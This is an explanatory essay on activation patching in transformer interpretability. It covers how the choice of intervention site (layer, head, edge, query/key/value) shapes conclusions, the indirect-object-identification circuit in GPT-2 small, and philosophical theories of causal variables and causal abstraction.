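# How the granularity of intervention sites changes what activation patching can show

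## Activation patching and the sites inside a transformer

Activation patching is a way to find which internal parts of a neural network are responsible for a particular answer. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation. It is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can understand.

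Most of the networks that researchers patch are transformers, the architecture of current language models. Researchers often patch an attention head, a small unit that carries information from earlier words in a text to later ones. The head computes a weight for every earlier word, then adds up information from those words in proportion to the weights. Replacing the head's output overwrites the result of both steps. If the replacement changes the model's answer from Mary to John, it shows that the head's output affected the answer, but not whether the cause was the weights, the information, or only the two in combination. Researchers disagree about how much this ambiguity matters.

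### The procedure

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) work through a simple case in which a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher wants to know which parts of the model process the landmark.

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal values. This is the donor run.
2. Choose a site, meaning the place in the computation where the replacement will happen.
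3. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in". This is the receiving run. When the computation reaches the site, overwrite the value there with the saved one, and let the model compute everything that follows in the ordinary way.
4. Compare the output with that of an unpatched run. If "Paris" has gained on "Rome", the site held something about the landmark.

Researchers usually repeat this over many sites, for instance every layer or every head, and map the effects.

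Patching can only detect the parts of a model that respond to what differs between the two prompts. A donor run on "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate the parts that store the language of the prompt, but would reveal little about landmarks. Other parts may register that the sentence is a statement about a place, but they do the same thing in both runs, so patching them changes nothing, even if the answer depends on them heavily.

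The usual measure of change is the logit difference. A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the score of the correct answer minus the score of a rival. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put the effect of a patch on a common scale:

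$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{receiving}}}{LD_{\text{donor}} - LD_{\text{receiving}}}$$

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the patched run favours the donor's answer as strongly as the donor run did. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probability as a measure because the parts of a transformer add to logits. A part that adds 2 to one logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A weakness of the logit difference is that it also rises when a patch only lowers the wrong answer's logit.

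What a patch tests depends on its direction. Usually one prompt produces the behaviour under study and the other is a corrupted version that does not. Copying a value from the intact run into the corrupted one, called "denoising", tests whether the site is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying from the corrupted run into the intact one, called "noising", tests whether the model needs the site. If it does, the patch destroys the behaviour.

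Restoring a component and destroying it can lead to different conclusions about whether it matters. Suppose component C gives the right answer only if both A and B are right. Restoring A alone achieves nothing, since B is still corrupted, but destroying A breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A works, and destroying it does no harm because B is enough. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a case close to the second. Restoring part of the second attention layer brought a copying task back to full accuracy, although the first layer had already written the answer and the model could do the task without the second. The value restored at a late site also reflects the intact versions of everything before it, so the patch brings in the work of many earlier components that were not themselves patched.

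### Inside a transformer

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard description of a transformer's internals. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and components pass information to each other by reading from it and adding to it. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model used in much of the patching literature, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

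A layer has two parts. First comes an attention block, which in GPT-2 small consists of 12 heads working side by side, and then an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron). For a token $i$ with stream vector $x_i$, a head does the following:

- It computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ from the current token, and from every token $j$ up to and including the current one a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$. The matrices $W$ are fixed once training ends.
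- It takes the dot product of the query with each key, which is large where the two match.
- It passes these scores through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern.
- It averages the value vectors with those weights and multiplies the result by one more matrix, the output projection $W_O$.

In one line, the head's output is pattern times values:

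$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

Queries and keys affect the output only through the attention pattern $A$, which determines where information comes from, while the value vectors determine what gets moved. Elhage and colleagues stress that these operations are separable, but the head adds a single vector to the residual stream that combines the effects of both.

The heads in a layer all read the same stream and their outputs are added together, so no head receives the output of another head in that layer. The MLP block works on each token separately, passing its vector through a hidden layer of neurons with a non-linear function.

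GPT-2 also normalises the residual stream before each block reads it, and again before computing the logits. It subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned linear map. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out of their account because they treat it as little more than a rescaling. But the divisor depends on the whole vector, so patching one head's contribution also slightly changes the scale at which later components read all the others.

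### The sites, from coarse to fine

| Site | What the patch replaces | What keeps its value from the receiving run |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at one layer and token | Everything that the model has summed up for that token so far | The streams of all other tokens at that layer |
| Output of a layer's attention or MLP block | The vector that the block adds | The sum to which the block adds it |
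| Output of one head | That head's share of the attention block's output | The other heads of the layer, and all earlier layers |
| Edge between two components | The earlier component's output, as one chosen later component reads it | The same output, as every other component reads it |
| Operation inside a head | A query, a key, a value vector or the attention pattern | The head's other ingredients |
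| Neuron or subspace | One coordinate of a vector, or a few directions in it | The rest of the vector |

After any patch, the model recomputes everything downstream. The whole output of a block or head is a module-level variable, while a query, key or value vector or an attention pattern is an operation-level variable. A node patch passes the patched value to every later component, while an edge patch passes it only to a chosen one.

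Papers use "layer output" in two ways. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) defines a layer's output as its input plus what attention and the MLP add, which makes it identical to the next layer's input. Patching a layer's output in this sense means patching the residual stream, which includes the contributions of all earlier layers.

Searching these coarse sites takes little compute because there are few of them. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the units on which researchers intervene, recommend them only as starting points because a full layer encodes many features at once. Even when a layer clearly contains the information, researchers cannot tell how the model encodes or uses it.

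Patching a head can affect heads in later layers, but not those in the same layer or earlier ones. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) swaps the outputs of two heads in layer 9 of GPT-2 small and compares twenty other heads known to take part in the same task. Ten are in layers 10 and 11, the model's last two, where the swap can affect them, and ten are in layer 8 or earlier, where it cannot.

Patches inside an attention head are harder to confine to that head in many newer models, which use grouped-query attention, where several heads share one set of keys and values. *Weight Patching* (2026) warns that a head in such a model is no longer a cleanly separate unit. Overwriting a shared key affects every head in the group.

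At the finest level, a patch doesn't have to use the network's own coordinates. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, which is to multiply the vector by an invertible matrix $W$, swap some of the new coordinates, and transform back.

$$\hat h = W^{-1}\big((I - D)\,W h_{\text{receiving}} + D\,W h_{\text{donor}}\big)$$

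Here $D$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates to swap and zeros elsewhere. If $W$ is the identity, this is ordinary neuron patching. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers have to find any other $W$, usually by training extra parameters that were not part of the model.

A November 2026 experiment in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma et al., 2026) shows how much the choice of site can change the result. A vision-language model received a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter in it, and a question asking for the letter inside a named shape. The donor and receiving runs used different images and questions, so that each kind of information a patch might carry over led to a different letter. For example, the question might be about a star in the receiving run and a heart in the donor run. All the patches acted at the token that names the shape.

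In 85.9% of cases, replacing the outputs of 16 heads made the model read the letter from the panel that the donor run had selected. Replacing only the queries in 8 heads made it look for a heart in its own image (81.0%). Replacing the keys in 8 heads with those from the donor image made it give the letter at the star's position in that image (83.1%). Replacing the value vectors in the original 16 heads with the donor image's left the answer unchanged in 95.4% of cases. The researchers selected the query and key heads in separate searches, but the three sets overlap heavily and contain only 18 distinct heads in total.

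Patching only the outputs would have shown that these heads pass on a location, but not that the location comes from matching a request in the queries against a layout in the keys. Gandikota and colleagues explain that swapping the values had no effect because the values carry only the panel's location, which is the same in both images. The null result therefore does not show that the values are unused.

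### Indirect object identification

The most common task in arguments about patching comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). GPT-2 small receives an unfinished sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The competing answer is "John", the subject, whose name appears twice.

The logit difference here is the score of "Mary" minus that of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences it averaged 3.56, and the model scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. The model can still get a sentence wrong when it scores a third word above both names. The average probability of the correct name was 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% in its own run of the task.

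Two kinds of head matter most. Name Mover heads (9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, numbered by layer and then head) act at the last token of the prompt. They attend to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name into the output. S-Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) act at the same token in earlier layers. They attend mainly to the second "John", and their output feeds into the Name Movers' queries and reduces the Name Movers' attention to "John". Without that signal, the Name Movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

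The supporting heads include Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads, which detect that a name has occurred before and where. Negative Name Movers (10.7 and 11.10) lower the score of the correct answer, and Backup Name Movers contribute little until the regular Name Movers are removed.

Wang and colleagues found the heads mostly with edge patches, working backwards from the logits. Simpler patches on whole head outputs give less consistent results. Zhang and Nanda restored one head at a time and detected only one of the three Name Movers. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) also restored single heads, but ranked exactly those three highest. The two studies used different donor prompts and different criteria for counting a head as detected, which is probably enough to explain the different results.

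Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 heads, where a circuit is a part of the network's computational graph that carries out the task. They measured its faithfulness, or how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour, by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference was then 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of the performance. The heads did not achieve this entirely alone, because the MLP blocks stayed in place and the model cannot do the task without them.

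High faithfulness also does not guarantee that the list of heads is complete. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because the backup heads compensated. Someone relying on that knockout would have concluded that the Name Movers were nearly irrelevant.

Patching the outputs of the four S-Inhibition heads can change two signals at once, which Wang and colleagues separated by varying the donor sentences while keeping the site the same. They first replaced all four outputs with outputs from sentences in which the two people had swapped roles, and the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, an almost complete reversal. They then built donor sentences that reversed one property at a time. Reversing only the position of the first "John" brought the difference to −0.99, and reversing only which name was repeated brought it to 1.77.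 A sum of two signals, with a weight of 2.31 on the position and 0.99 on the name, fits the results with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference.

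## What theories of causation require of a variable and an intervention

When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the S-Inhibition heads, they changed two signals at once, one about a name's position and one about which name it was. Experiments in other fields have the same problem, since a diet or a school reform usually changes several things together. Statisticians and philosophers have worked out fairly exact rules for when such a change shows that one variable causes another. These rules work well when it is clear what the variable is, but less well when it is a blend of other variables with different effects.

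### What counts as an intervention

Interventionism is the theory of causation closest to what researchers do when they patch a network, and the philosopher James Woodward has developed one of its most detailed versions. On this view, X causes Y if some intervention that changes X would also change Y, in given background conditions. X and Y must be variables, which can take more than one value. Woodward takes this literally in *Downward Causation and Levels*, where he says that a cell membrane cannot be a cause because it is a thing rather than a variable, but the voltage across it can. By the same standard, an attention head is not a cause, though its output vector may be one.

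Many ways of changing X prove nothing about its effects. Atmospheric pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings storms. If an experimenter checks the pressure and sets the needle to match, the needle will go on predicting storms, although it has no influence on them. A useless drug can seem to cure people if the act of giving it raises their hopes. To exclude such cases, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an entry that Woodward wrote, lists four conditions for an intervention $I$ on X with respect to Y:

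1. $I$ is the only cause of X, so that whatever used to determine X no longer does.
2. $I$ does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X, as the placebo effect does.
3. Nothing that causes $I$ also affects Y by a route that bypasses X, as the pressure does in the barometer case.
4. $I$ leaves every other cause of Y at the value it had, apart from those on the path from $I$ through X to Y.

These conditions mention causes, so they can't reduce causation to something more basic. Woodward accepts this but denies that it makes the account viciously circular. To check the conditions, an experimenter has to know how $I$ relates to $X$ and to the other causes of $Y$, but doesn't already have to know whether $X$ causes $Y$.

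An experiment on nerve cells shows how the conditions can be met in practice. The voltage across a cell's membrane affects the membrane's ion channels, and the currents through those channels change the voltage in turn. Hodgkin and Huxley used a voltage clamp to hold the voltage at a chosen level. The channels could then no longer influence the voltage, so any response in them had to come from the voltage. Patching a site in a network similarly cuts it off from its usual causes.

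The computer scientist Judea Pearl defines interventions more abstractly. His causal models are lists of equations, one for each variable. An intervention, written $do(X=x)$, replaces the equation for X with $X=x$ and leaves the others unchanged. This definition doesn't require that anyone could carry out the change, or even that the change makes sense. For example, one can write an equation that makes an animal warm-blooded if it is a kitten and cold-blooded if it is a lizard, and then "set" the animal to kitten. Woodward is inclined to also require a coherent account of what the change would consist in. Changing the moon's pull on the tides meets this requirement, because Newtonian theory describes what would happen if the pull were different, but turning a lizard into a kitten does not.

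With either definition, the effect of changing X from $x'$ to $x$ is a difference between two outcomes under intervention, in the same background circumstances $B$:

$$\text{effect} = Y_{do(x),B} - Y_{do(x'),B}$$

X can be a cause of Y even if intervening on X has zero effect on Y. Suppose that raising X by one unit directly raises Y by 2, but also raises Z by one unit, which lowers Y by 2. No intervention on X alone will change Y. If a separate intervention holds Z fixed, raising X by one unit raises Y by 2. Woodward therefore distinguishes total causes from direct causes, and X here is a direct cause of Y but not a total cause. Node patches and edge patches differ in a similar way.

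Backup mechanisms can hide a cause too. If one gene complex produces a trait and another switches on only when the first fails, knocking out the first may change nothing. A geneticist can reveal the first complex's effect by holding the second inactive and then varying the first. Researchers need the same kind of combined intervention to account for the Backup Name Movers in GPT-2 small.

### Setting total cholesterol to medium

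All these definitions assume that it does not matter how someone sets X to a given value. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines use a made-up medical example to show how much can go wrong when this assumption is false.

Researchers find that total cholesterol is correlated with heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. They don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol, LDL, which tends to cause heart disease, and HDL, which tends to prevent it. HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL in 40%, independently of each other. Total cholesterol is low if both are low, medium if exactly one is high, and high if both are high.

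| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.08 | 0.3 |

If nobody intervenes, the rate of heart disease in the whole population is the average of the last column, weighted by the shares:

$$0.48(0.4) + 0.12(0.1) + 0.32(0.8) + 0.08(0.3) = 0.484$$

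Suppose a doctor sets everyone's total cholesterol to medium. The rate falls to 0.1 if the treatment does this by making HDL high and LDL low, but rises to 0.8 if it makes LDL high and HDL low. The instruction "set total cholesterol to medium" covers both cases, so it doesn't even determine whether the treatment will help or harm. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous.

Observing people whose total cholesterol is already medium does not help, because their rate of heart disease, about 0.61, reflects how many of them happen to have each mix and matches the rate under neither treatment. A randomised trial does not help either. If the drug on trial brought half the patients to medium by one route and half by the other, the trial would find a rate of 0.45, which would suggest a small benefit. A drug that worked differently would give another rate. Spirtes and Scheines point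 out that the researchers could not learn from the trial that their result depended on the method. It would be more honest to report the whole range, to put probabilities on the different mixes and average over them, or to say "can't tell".

Holding a third factor constant, the usual way to deal with confounding, doesn't solve this problem. If researchers hold LDL constant and change total cholesterol, they are just changing HDL. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong, 2022) argues that some misleading associations come from a poor choice of variables, and that researchers can fix them only by choosing different variables.

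Spirtes and Scheines then change the probabilities of heart disease to 0.1 when total cholesterol is low, 0.3 when it is medium, and 0.8 when it is high. Setting the total to medium can still mean either of two physical changes, depending on which kind of cholesterol is high, but both now give a risk of 0.3, so the manipulation has a determinate effect on heart disease.

The effect of setting total cholesterol is not determinate for every outcome, however. In both versions, HDL also causes Disease 1, with a probability of 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low. Someone who reaches medium cholesterol through high HDL therefore has a much greater risk of Disease 1 than someone who reaches it through high LDL. So whether total cholesterol is a good causal variable depends on what it is supposed to cause.

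The second version poses a problem for finding good coarse variables in data because it violates "faithfulness", a common assumption in algorithms that infer causes from statistics. Faithfulness means that when two variables are independent, the reason is the structure of the causal graph and not a coincidence in the numbers. In the second version, HDL and LDL both influence heart disease, yet heart disease is independent of them once the total is known. This happens only because the two risks at medium are exactly equal. Strict faithfulness therefore implies that the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease can't be determinate, so Spirtes and Scheines have to relax the assumption to allow this case. Their method can then show from the data that total cholesterol is safe to use for predicting heart disease, whereas in the first version it returns "can't tell".

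Even the direction of causation can depend on how one manipulates a coarse variable. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives an example in which $X_1$ causes $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ causes $X_2$. Suppose a researcher looks only at the averages, $\bar X$ of the two X's and $\bar Y$ of the two Y's. If the available actions change $X_1$ and $Y_1$, then changing $\bar X$ changes $\bar Y$ but not the other way round. If they change $X_2$ and $Y_2$, causation appears to run from $\bar Y$ to $\bar X$. The paper gives a pessimistic view of how often everyday coarse variables avoid this dependence.

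A more practical response is to specify the method of intervention in the claim. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires modellers to state how each high-level intervention works at the lower level. If doctors change total cholesterol only with a few diets that have similar effects on HDL and LDL, a model that uses the total may predict quite well, but its error grows if they can use any diet. This seems right, but it limits the conclusion to those diets, and the doctors would have to start again with a new drug.

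### Which variables to choose

The cholesterol researchers could have avoided their mistake by measuring HDL and LDL, but Woodward thinks finer variables are not always better. In a 2018 talk, *Levels*, Woodward calls the right level of analysis an empirical matter that depends on the system and on what one wants to explain. The talk gives three criteria for a good variable. The first is that it figures in invariant relationships, which continue to hold when background conditions change. The second is that these relationships are specific, which roughly means that a cause influences particular things rather than everything at once. The third, conditional independence, matters most when choosing between coarse and fine variables.

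*Downward Causation and Levels* explains that idea with a gas. A huge number of molecular arrangements give the same temperature, and describing one completely takes six numbers per molecule, or more than $10^{24}$ in all. But once the temperature and the other large-scale variables are fixed, the particular arrangement makes almost no difference to the pressure, so an explanation of the pressure can leave out the molecules.

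Let $U$ be a coarse variable, $L$ the finer variables that realise it, and $E$ the effect of interest. Suppose that intervening on either $U$ or $L$ can change $E$. If an intervention holds $U$ at some value $u$, and no variation in $L$ compatible with $u$ changes $E$, then $L$ is irrelevant to $E$ conditional on $U$, and it is legitimate to treat $U$ as the cause. Total cholesterol passes this test in the second version of the example but fails it in the first, where the risk goes from 0.1 to 0.8 while the total stays at medium.

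On Woodward's account, a coarse variable does not count as a cause of an effect if setting it to the same value has different results for that effect depending on how it is set. This requirement follows from how interventionists read conditional claims. Suppose that Y equals 3 only when X is exactly 1.5, and that X is in fact 1.5. On a standard philosophical analysis, the claim "if X were between 1 and 3, Y would be 3" is true, because X is already between 1 and 3 and Y is 3. Interventionists consider the claim false, because most ways of putting X between 1 and 3 would not make Y equal 3. "Medium total cholesterol" is like "between 1 and 3" in that there are many ways to bring it about.

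Few variables meet the requirement perfectly, and Woodward suggests that it may be enough if the fine details are irrelevant for most values, or for the values that are likely to occur, or if they explain only a little of the variation in the effect. Each of these weaker conditions allows some ambiguity. A variable may also meet the requirement for one effect but not for another. For example, the voltage across a whole membrane is enough to explain the overall shape of a nerve impulse, but to explain how the branches of the cell behave, researchers may need models with up to 1,000 separate compartments.

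Woodward claims only that coarse variables are permissible where conditional independence holds, not that they are better than finer ones. People often have to use them because nobody can track $10^{24}$ numbers. Dong adds that coarse variables are easier to measure and cover a wider range of cases, which may justify some ambiguity. For example, two habitats with the same number of species can differ greatly in stability because their species interact differently. But among habitats with similar interactions, the number of species may still be usable as a cause of stability.

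Researchers also have to decide which variables can belong to the same model. Under Woodward's test of "independent fixability", it must be logically, mathematically and conceptually possible to set each variable to any of its values, whatever the values of the others. Saying hello and saying hello loudly fail this test because nobody can say hello loudly without saying hello. Total cholesterol fails alongside HDL and LDL because those two parts determine the total. An attention head's output passes alongside the head's attention pattern and value vectors because a program can overwrite the output whatever their values.

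If a model does include a coarse variable together with its parts, the fourth condition on interventions seems to rule out intervening on the coarse variable. Total cholesterol cannot change unless HDL or LDL changes, and both are causes of heart disease. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, answers that an intervention on a coarse variable is allowed to change whatever realises it, since otherwise no coarse variable could cause anything. On this account, a change in LDL that comes with a change in total cholesterol does not make the intervention fat-handed, which would mean that it alters the outcome by a route other than its target. This answer removes a general objection to coarse variables, but the two ways of reaching medium cholesterol still lead to different risks.

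Whether an action counts as intervening on a variable also depends on which other variables are in the chosen set. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, defines a manipulation of a variable as an action that sets it and leaves the other variables in the set alone. An action that meets this definition no longer does if researchers add a variable that it also disturbs. Spirtes raises a related worry about brain imaging, where researchers measure thousands of tiny regions and group them into larger ones before asking which affects which. A group may combine regions that do different jobs, and then, as with total cholesterol, the effect of setting the larger region may depend on how its parts are set.

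### The dispute over consistency

Epidemiologists argue about the same difficulty under the name of consistency. Write $Y_i(x)$ for the outcome that person $i$ would have under treatment $x$, and $X_i$ and $Y_i$ for the treatment and outcome that the person actually had. To learn about the former from the latter, researchers rely on a rule:

$$\text{if } X_i = x, \text{ then } Y_i = Y_i(x)$$

The rule uses $Y_i(x)$, which is well defined only if person $i$ has one outcome under treatment $x$, however the treatment came about. This is doubtful for some treatments. People can reach a given body weight through exercise, surgery or illness, and there is little reason to expect each route to lead to the same lifespan.

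Cole and Frangakis (2009), in *The Consistency Statement in Causal Inference*, asked whether the rule is a definition or an assumption, and concluded that it is an assumption, one that excludes side effects of the way in which people receive the treatment. VanderWeele (2009), in *Concerning the Consistency Assumption in Causal Inference*, then separated two ideas that the rule runs together. Let $k$ and $k'$ be two ways of giving treatment $x$. Treatment-variation irrelevance is the assumption that the choice between them makes no difference:

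$$Y_i(x,k) = Y_i(x,k')$$

One can drop the $k$ and write $Y_i(x)$ only if this holds for every pair of versions. Consistency in the narrower sense then connects $Y_i(x)$ to the outcomes observed in the study.

Pearl (2010) replied in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* that the rule is a theorem, not a definition or an assumption. In Pearl's framework, $Y_x(u)$ is the value that Y takes in circumstances $u$ after one replaces the equation for X with $X=x$. If X would have had the value $x$ in those circumstances anyway, the replacement changes neither the value of X nor any other equation, so Y keeps its value too. If a real treatment has side effects, Pearl advises adding them to the causal model rather than changing the rule.

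The theorem is correct, but it doesn't help the cholesterol researchers much. It applies only once they have a model in which heart disease depends on total cholesterol and on background factors that stay fixed when someone changes the total. The first version of the example has no such model, because any change in the total also changes the mix of HDL and LDL. Whether a suitable equation exists depends on the body, and VanderWeele's treatment-variation irrelevance states the condition that must hold. Pearl is right that the problem belongs in the modelling, but the researchers can't model it unless they know that HDL and LDL exist.

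More recent versions of the consistency requirement are somewhat weaker. As Dong describes them, different ways of setting X to $x$ need only lead to sufficiently similar probabilities for Y, not to the same outcome for each person. The second cholesterol example meets this standard because the probability is 0.3 either way.

Dong separates two reasons why studies of the same variable may disagree. The effect may be indeterminate, as with total cholesterol, and then researchers should usually replace the variable. Or the effect may be determinate, but one of the studies used a flawed intervention, such as a drug with side effects. Researchers can then keep the variable, but they need a better experiment or a correction in the analysis. They cannot tell which has happened from the conflicting results alone. Dong therefore calls an intervention well-defined if the effect of interest is determinate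 under ideal interventions and the available intervention allows researchers to identify that effect.

This is more permissive than the statistician Paul Holland's rule that only things an experimenter could in principle assign as treatments can be causes. Dong objects that the rule would exclude mass and chemical composition, which have well-understood effects. Dong also finds Pearl too relaxed about variables whose meaning people dispute. If one researcher takes a concept to consist of A, B and C, and another of only A and B, they will disagree about what an intervention on it would change, and more data would not settle the disagreement. Dong's example is race, where some people have genes in mind and others a social position.

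### Carrying interventionism over to neural networks

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner apply this tradition to artificial networks in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. They argue that researchers learn more about how a network works by changing its internal states than by scoring its answers or by probing (training a small classifier to read information from the network's activations). A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. An intervention can show that changing an internal state changes the output.

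Networks are in some ways ideal subjects for an interventionist. Researchers can set an activation exactly, leave all earlier computation unchanged, and repeat the run as often as they like. Hodgkin and Huxley needed a new device to control a single voltage this way. If the variable is the exact vector at a site, there is also little ambiguity about what the patch has set. The cholesterol problem returns when researchers describe the vector more coarsely, for instance as "the name of the subject", because many different vectors fit that description and these may have different effects.

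## The case for treating whole modules as causal variables

A coarse description such as "the name of the subject" is harmless if all the vectors that fit it have the same effect on the model's answer, as with total cholesterol in the second example. Researchers who patch whole layers and heads can apply this standard to their variables. They consider a coarse variable sound if interventions on it have the effects that a simpler causal model predicts, regardless of the finer-grained details.

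Woodward's point that finer variables are not always better also applies to networks. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers in one sense already know every low-level causal fact about a network, since they can write down all its weights and operations. But these facts don't explain how the network solves a task. A fine variable can even mislead. Suppose a bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that the crimson caused the peck wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet target.

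An attention head's output is also a good candidate for a natural variable. In GPT-2 small, later components receive only the vector that the head adds to the residual stream, not its queries, keys or attention pattern. Once a patch fixes that vector, nothing inside the head can affect the answer, so Woodward's conditional irrelevance holds exactly. But the vector is 768 numbers long, and researchers would need a second, simpler model to replace it with the short description they want of what it contributes.

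### Two models and a map between them

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed causal model $L$, here the network, and a simpler one $H$, here an algorithm that the network may be carrying out. To compare them, a researcher has to propose an alignment, which has two parts:

- For each variable in $H$, the alignment names a group of variables in $L$. The groups cannot overlap, and $H$ ignores any variable in $L$ that belongs to no group.
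- For each group, a function translates the group's values into values of the variable in $H$.

Together these give a function $\tau$, which translates a complete state of $L$ into a state of $H$, and a function $\omega$, which translates interventions on $L$ into interventions on $H$. Only interventions that set whole groups have a translation. $H$ is an abstraction of $L$ if, for every such intervention $i$,

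$$\tau(\text{Solve}(L_i)) = \text{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $L_i$ is the network after the intervention, and "Solve" gives the values that all its variables take. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention and then runs the algorithm. Both routes must give the same answer, so this is called a commuting condition.

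Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment is a combination of three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. A researcher who treats a head's output as a variable drops the head's queries and keys. If the researcher then describes the output as "the subject is John", they merge all the vectors that fit this description. Merging values is the risky operation. In the first cholesterol example, the condition fails because "medium" merges two mixes with different risks.

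An abstraction can satisfy the condition without being useful. As *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes, any circuit counts as an interpretation of itself. The same is true of a head's exact output vector, which is a safe variable but leaves the researcher with 768 unexplained numbers.

### Testing a claim about addition

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates the method with a small network that always correctly adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. A researcher suspects that the network first computes $S = a + b$ and then adds $c$, and that a particular site in the hidden layer represents $S$.

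Suppose the receiving input is (1, 2, 3) and the donor input is (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, replacing $S$ changes it from 3 to 9 while $c$ stays at 3, so the output should be 12. If the network also outputs 12 when the researcher patches the site, the result supports the hypothesis. An output of 6 would refute it, because it would mean that the patch had no effect. An output of 15 would also refute it, because it would mean that the site carries the whole sum.

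An output of 12 doesn't prove the hypothesis, because a site carrying $b + c$ would also give 12 (11 + 1), as would one carrying $a + c$ (10 + 2). The Stanford AI Lab's example uses (1, 3, 5) as the receiving input, which distinguishes the three possibilities.

| What the site carries | Output with receiving input (1, 2, 3) | Output with receiving input (1, 3, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 9 |
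| $a$ | 9 | 12 |
| $b$ | 9 | 11 |
| $c$ | 9 | 10 |
| $a + b$ | 12 | 14 |
| $b + c$ | 12 | 12 |
| $a + c$ | 12 | 13 |
| $a + b + c$ | 15 | 15 |

A researcher should also try donors that reach the same sum in different ways, such as (4, 5, 6) and (1, 8, 6). The algorithm has no variable that distinguishes 4 + 5 from 1 + 8, so both donors should give the same output. If they don't, "set $S$ to 9" is an ambiguous manipulation.

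A site can pass all these tests without containing a finished sum. It might hold $a$ and $b$ separately, with the network adding them later. Patching the whole site would give the same outputs whether the addition happens before or after that point. The tests would show that the rest of the network responds to the site only through $a + b$, which is enough to predict the effect of any whole-site patch. To find out where the addition happens, the researcher would have to patch part of the site.

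Real networks rarely match an algorithm on every input, so researchers report a score called interchange intervention accuracy. This is the share of patches after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For a set $D$ of pairs, each with a receiving input $r$ and a donor input $d$,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(r,d)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,L_{\text{site}\leftarrow \text{site}(d)}(r) = H_{S\leftarrow S(d)}(r)\,\big]$$

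The bracket is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't. If the donor and receiving inputs are always identical, the score is the network's ordinary accuracy. Otherwise the score can differ from accuracy. For example, a network that computes $b + c$ first may add perfectly and still score badly as an implementation of "$a + b$ first". On a yes-or-no task, guessing would score about 50%.

Researchers can check every patch in a small enough case, but only a sample in a language model. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand for a task with four shapes, in which the correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable for each pair, and the alignment assigns four neurons to each variable. Each of the four positions can hold any of three shapes, so there are 81 inputs. This gives 6,561 combinations of receiving and donor input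 for each intermediate variable, and 531,441 if a patch replaces both variables from separate donors. The network's output matched the algorithm's on all of them.

### From coarse patches to fine ones

Coarse variables also make the search manageable. GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP blocks, 144 heads, and 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse patches, for instance on the residual stream, then patching smaller components, and finally using edge patches to find which components interact.

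Edge patches can distinguish between causal structures that give the same results under node patching. For example, suppose patching either of two components, A and B, changes the output. A may act on the output through B, or it may act directly while B reads from A and strengthens or weakens the effect.

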